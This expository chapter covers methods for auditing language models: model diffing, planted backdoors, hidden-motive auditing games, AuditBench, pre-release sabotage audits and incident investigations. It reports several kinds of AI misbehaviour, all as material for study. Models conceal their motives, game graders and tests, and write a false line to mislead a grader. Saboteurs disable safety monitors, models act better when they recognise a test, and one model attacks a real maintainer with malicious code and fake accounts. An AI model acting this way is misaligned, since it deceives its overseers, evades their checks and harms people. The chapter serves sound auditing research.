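Two models from different companies have no common starting point. Their neurons don't correspond, and their activations may differ in length, so an auditor can't subtract one model's activations from the other's. An auditor can still compare them with a crosscoder, because its reading and writing directions can have a different length for each model.

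Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. These models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched stretches of text that cover the same words. They then trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations.

Crosscoder training can also be biased against exclusive features, the opposite of the bias in the Gemma experiment. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one, so training tends to learn exclusive features late or not at all. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder counters this bias by reserving some features for each model from the start and fixing their writing directions for the other model at zero.

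In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but produced more false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard them but can't investigate a feature that the crosscoder missed.

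Comparisons of real models revealed a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with the Qwen feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Amplifying the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature, which was less exclusive to that model, and missed the Llama feature.

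This design forces the zeros, so they aren't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. The researchers added a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate each exclusive feature, steered both models, and had a language model compare the results. More dedicated features than standard crosscoder features failed to carry over. The other model might still represent those concepts in a way that a linear map can't capture.

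### Faults that both versions share

Comparing two versions of a model hides whatever they have in common. If the general language model already lowered the scores of women with career breaks by 0.6 points and the fine-tuned model lowers them by the same amount, the comparison shows no difference, even though the penalty is still there.

One stage of training can also introduce a fault that becomes visible at a later stage. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models learned to call a tool under an attacker's control. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Zhang then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using clean data and an unmodified reward. Because the attacker's tool always returned correct answers, the models received a higher reward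 for calling it than for solving the task, and the attack's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training.

An auditor who compared the models before and after reinforcement learning would see the increase but find nothing wrong with that stage's data or reward. To trace the cause, the auditor would need the version from before the poisoned fine-tuning. Auditors can do this if developers keep a copy of the model from each stage.

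Comparing unrelated models can reveal some inherited faults. The censorship feature in Qwen might be present in every version of that model, and it stood out only in a comparison with Llama. But a bias that both companies' models absorbed from similar web text would not show up in this comparison either.

### From a difference to a fault

Training is meant to cause many of these changes. For example, Gemma's developers presumably wanted its chat-only features for refusals and the features that respond to chat-format markers. Calling a change a fault requires an outside standard, as with any unintended dependency, and evidence that the feature affects the output.

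A feature that hasn't changed can also take part in a new interaction. In the earlier example, "woman" contributes 1.0 and "career break" contributes 1.2 to a target that lowers the applicant's score. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the target's threshold, lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5.

| "woman" | "career break" | Penalty, old version | Penalty, new version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
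| on | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Both source features have the same directions and strengths as before, so a crosscoder trained on the layer where they appear would list them as shared by the two versions. The average change on unrelated text would be zero. An auditor comparing neurons would find the altered target only by looking at its weights or running the model on the CV of a woman with a career break.

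An auditor who suspects this interaction can compute the second difference in both versions, which takes eight runs in all. If the second difference has changed, the auditor can restore the old weights in the new version one component at a time and check whether the penalty disappears. As with patching, restoring one component may change very little if another has the same effect.

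## How well audits find planted and real faults

If an audit of the CV-screening model finds nothing, the model may have no faults, or the audit may have missed one. To measure how often audits miss faults, researchers plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and count how often the auditors find it. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

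Explanation methods did badly in early tests with planted faults. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers that relied on spurious cues. The methods they tested were of little use to people who did not already suspect the cue, especially when it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to a cue in networks that didn't use it. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues planted triggers in image classifiers, such as a small patch that makes the network give a particular wrong label. They tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of an image. The methods often failed to reveal the trigger even on images that contained it, and an auditor wouldn't normally have such images.

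### The blind auditing game of 2025

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden motive in a language model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model was trained. It first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

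To win one auditing game, teams had to find the objective behind all of a model's odd behaviours, which was to exploit the known errors of reward models. Noticing one behaviour, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, was not enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams succeeded. Success depended heavily on access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that even the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the behaviour back to the documents that had caused it.

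People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had language models play it. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include a win about 43% of the time, so much of the gain could come from extra attempts, provided that the process includes a way to identify the right answer. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated both figures.

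The agents could find the planted fault with a feature dictionary trained on the model's own training data, but not with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. The successful dictionary may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the fault. The training data may contain no such text for a fault that arises naturally.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this help. They gave the auditing agent no training data and used only generic text to train a dictionary and a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into paragraphs. The agent found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in fewer than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned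 "known reward model biases". The dictionary had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal a motive that the model conceals, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depends on which layer the auditor examines. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and the researchers had chosen the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there. They had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, and checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

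When the agent had only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, it searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. With all the training data, it did worse because it assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single planted motive can't establish which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems. Some of the behaviours are interactions. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, so its feedback depends jointly on the quality of the work and who is asking.

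Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to the behaviour. They trained one model in each pair only on examples of evasive answers, and the other with KTO, which also trains the model away from examples of confessions.

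The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used whatever tool the researchers provided, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous rule. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour.

The three most useful tools make a model produce text outside its usual role. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. Persona sampling makes it write the user's next message. Text completion removes the chat format, so the model continues a given text.

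| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion, with prompts by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts by a second model | 51.6% |
| Persona sampling, with prompts by a second model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts by a second model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
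| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools read or change activations: two kinds of steering, a feature dictionary, the logit lens and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training examples come from texts for which researchers already know the answer. Auditors can easily ask it about a specific suspicion, but it can also use the question to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

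Activation oracles were among the better tools of this kind in AuditBench, but how much the tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model. For models that had learned from documents and then from evasive answers, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the gain was less than one point. For models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

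Much of the best tool's success also came from one kind of model. That tool, text completion with prompts from a second model, succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents and evasive answers, where the training data was largely plain text. On models trained on conversations and with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

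### Good evidence that the agent does not use

Some tools gave the right evidence but still did not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The simplest cause was that the agent did not use the tools it had. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied words that the audited model would probably have said anyway. This explains why the same techniques worked much better when a second model wrote the prompts.

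Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test hypotheses taken from Petri. With the summaries, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models produced false confessions, which the agent pursued.

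The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the dictionary showed features for the input and output format of competition problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. It did better with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where the features were directly about the topic. The dictionary raised the agent's successes on that model from 1 to 8 in 16 runs. Activation oracles raised them to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

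A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might close part of this gap. Claude Opus 5.5, the auditor in the blind test on adapters, identified more behaviours when it had neuron readings. However, it could also compare each model with its earlier version, so the better result may not be due entirely to the stronger auditor.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

The most serious objection to these scores is that they may measure how researchers planted the fault rather than how well a tool finds faults. AuditBench already suggests this, but its models differ in how strongly they show a behaviour, and a stronger behaviour may be easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difference. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes,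 a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

They used seven training methods. Six add the quirk to a finished model using example conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. (Preference training, or DPO, shows the model two answers and makes the better one more likely.) The seventh repeats a stage of the model's original preference training with part of the data altered to contain the quirk, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a fault. The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when the context called for it. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the seventh method's model.

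They also made 96 models by distillation, training each fresh model on the answers of a model with a different architecture that already had the quirk. Activation oracles then read the models' activations on unrelated prompts, and a language model that hadn't been given a description of the quirk tried to identify it from the oracles' answers.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications |
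|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a finished model given preference training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a model with altered original training | 4.8% |

Someone who tested activation oracles only on directly trained models would greatly overestimate how well they find the same quirks in distilled models. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that direct training leaves a trace of the unnatural texts it uses, while in distillation the quirk appears only in otherwise ordinary answers.

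No simple correction to the scores would solve the problem, because the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. New training data for the submarine quirk made it harder to find. Adding unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding such data reliably hides the traces of narrow training. Chance seems unlikely to explain the differences, since changing the order of the training data had little effect. But the researchers could check this only for the baking quirk, which was hard to find in any case.

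Most of the better results came from comparing a model's activations with those of an earlier version, and the tools did worse when no earlier version was available. An outside auditor of a released model may not have one.

The models had only about a billion parameters, and their quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. Even so, if detection varies this much among models that behave alike, a high score on one kind of test model is weak evidence that an audit will find faults nobody planted.

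### Making test models more realistic

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposes checking test models for damage before using them. A test model should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. It should also keep the base model's knowledge and conversational ability, and its written reasoning and activations should look normal on unrelated prompts.

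Published test models often fail these checks. One collection contains models that learned to give a yes-or-no decision by a hidden rule. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no explanation, so questioning it was pointless. A sample of 80 models from this collection averaged 86% of the base model's conversational quality and 47% of the naturalness of its reasoning. Retraining with preference pairs largely repaired the damage.

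Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens revealed more about a model's quirk when the model had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. So although one might expect damaged models to be easier to audit because they look abnormal, an unrealistic test model can also make a tool look worse.

They recommend preference training, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the base model:

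W = (1 − q)·W_base + q·W_trained.

At q = 1 the model keeps everything it learned, and at q = 0 it is the base model. For one model with a planted medical bias, lowering q to 0.8 did not change how often the bias appeared, but lowering it to 0.6 made the bias too rare to be useful. As q fell, the model regained medical accuracy and its reasoning looked more natural. The researchers also advise against mixing in general chat data, which Minder and colleagues had suggested as a way to hide traces in the activations. In these medical models, the activations had almost no readable trace to hide, and the chat data changed the style of the reasoning. Models trained with it wrote 11.1% of their reasoning as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model.

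The medical test models resemble the CV-screening case. Given a case description, they favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent examined 163 of these models and found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. When it could only chat with the models, the agent did best on those that mentioned the patient's group in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

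The proposed checks don't yet predict how hard a model will be to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more in models with the racial bias when their medical accuracy was higher, but less in models with the gender bias when their conversational quality was higher. These are only correlations. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise for the checks without making their models more realistic.

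### Audits before release

Developers have also tested the audits they run on their own new models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor, and two had not. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to judge them.

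The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, many with clear statements of intent, but was lost when Petri averaged them with thousands of others.

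The result shows that this kind of audit can catch open sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide their behaviour or recognise tests, and the saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the researcher more chances to notice. But the harmless models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

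This test relied on the models' behaviour, but Anthropic also inspects activations before release. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although the model's written reasoning mentioned neither. The script proves that the line was false, but the only evidence of why the model wrote it comes from the descriptions, which can contain invented details.

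Anthropic therefore looks for independent support before trusting such a description. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers found this support in altered prompts, training data and a graph of dictionary features. They also tested whether they could use the reconstructor to identify false statements automatically. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so this method can't replace an outside check on any single statement.

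### Investigations after an incident

An incident investigation looks for the cause of a fault that has already appeared. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists attacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, among the incidents that need investigating. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of effort into this work. These investigations often depend on how the model interpreted its situation when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

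One of the incidents occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the investigators replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results, which came from changing the input rather than reading activations, are strong evidence that the model did not simply mistake the target for part of the exercise.

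### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team now picks safety problems for which its skills are especially useful, and measures progress on test tasks with clear results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, describes the aim as solving problems that can be studied in today's models, and urges other researchers to do the same.

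Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main goal had been to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes. Lindsey gives the incidents as one reason, and another is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

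The case for the change is strong if developers need to investigate incidents now and can't wait for a complete account of a network. But test tasks are a good measure of progress only if they are realistic, so the findings of Szablewski and colleagues matter more under the new priorities. Narrower work may also leave interactions unexplained unless they cause problems that someone notices.

### What a clean audit establishes

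The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit would have found the fault. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects such behaviours with probability d, the suspicion after a clean result is

0.10·(1 − d) / (0.10·(1 − d) + 0.90).

The suspicion falls to 4.5% if d = 58%, the rate of the best tool in AuditBench. It falls only to 8.0% if d = 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models, and only to 9.6% if d = 4.8%, the rate of activation oracles on the hardest distilled models. The auditor of a real model doesn't know which of these rates applies.

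Repeating an audit with the same tool has limited value because the runs tend to miss the same things. When the agent in AuditBench used ordinary chat, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in almost every run but a planted scepticism about regulation in only 1 of 16. A different tool is more likely than another run of the same tool to find what the first run missed.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the audit. Anthropic's descriptions of activations showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested in 16% of its responses to a test of destructive coding, where it never voiced suspicion, and in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. In ordinary use, the rate was below 1%. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

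The benchmarks do not test whether auditors can find missing interactions. All 14 behaviours in AuditBench are things a model does, and an auditor who is good at finding them may still overlook a joint effect that the model should compute but doesn't. Finding a missing effect requires tasks with known answers, as in the search for patterns in a model's errors.

A company can make a clean audit result more informative by measuring how often auditors detect the fault it worries about. For the CV-screening model, it could use several methods, including distillation, to train 20 copies of the general model to penalise career breaks only in women's CVs, and add 20 copies without the penalty. If auditors who don't know which copies are which find the penalty in 18 of the first group and wrongly report it in one of the second, a clean audit of the real model is good evidence that it has no penalty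 of this kind. It would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't penalise applicants who list both a rural school and an unpaid internship.
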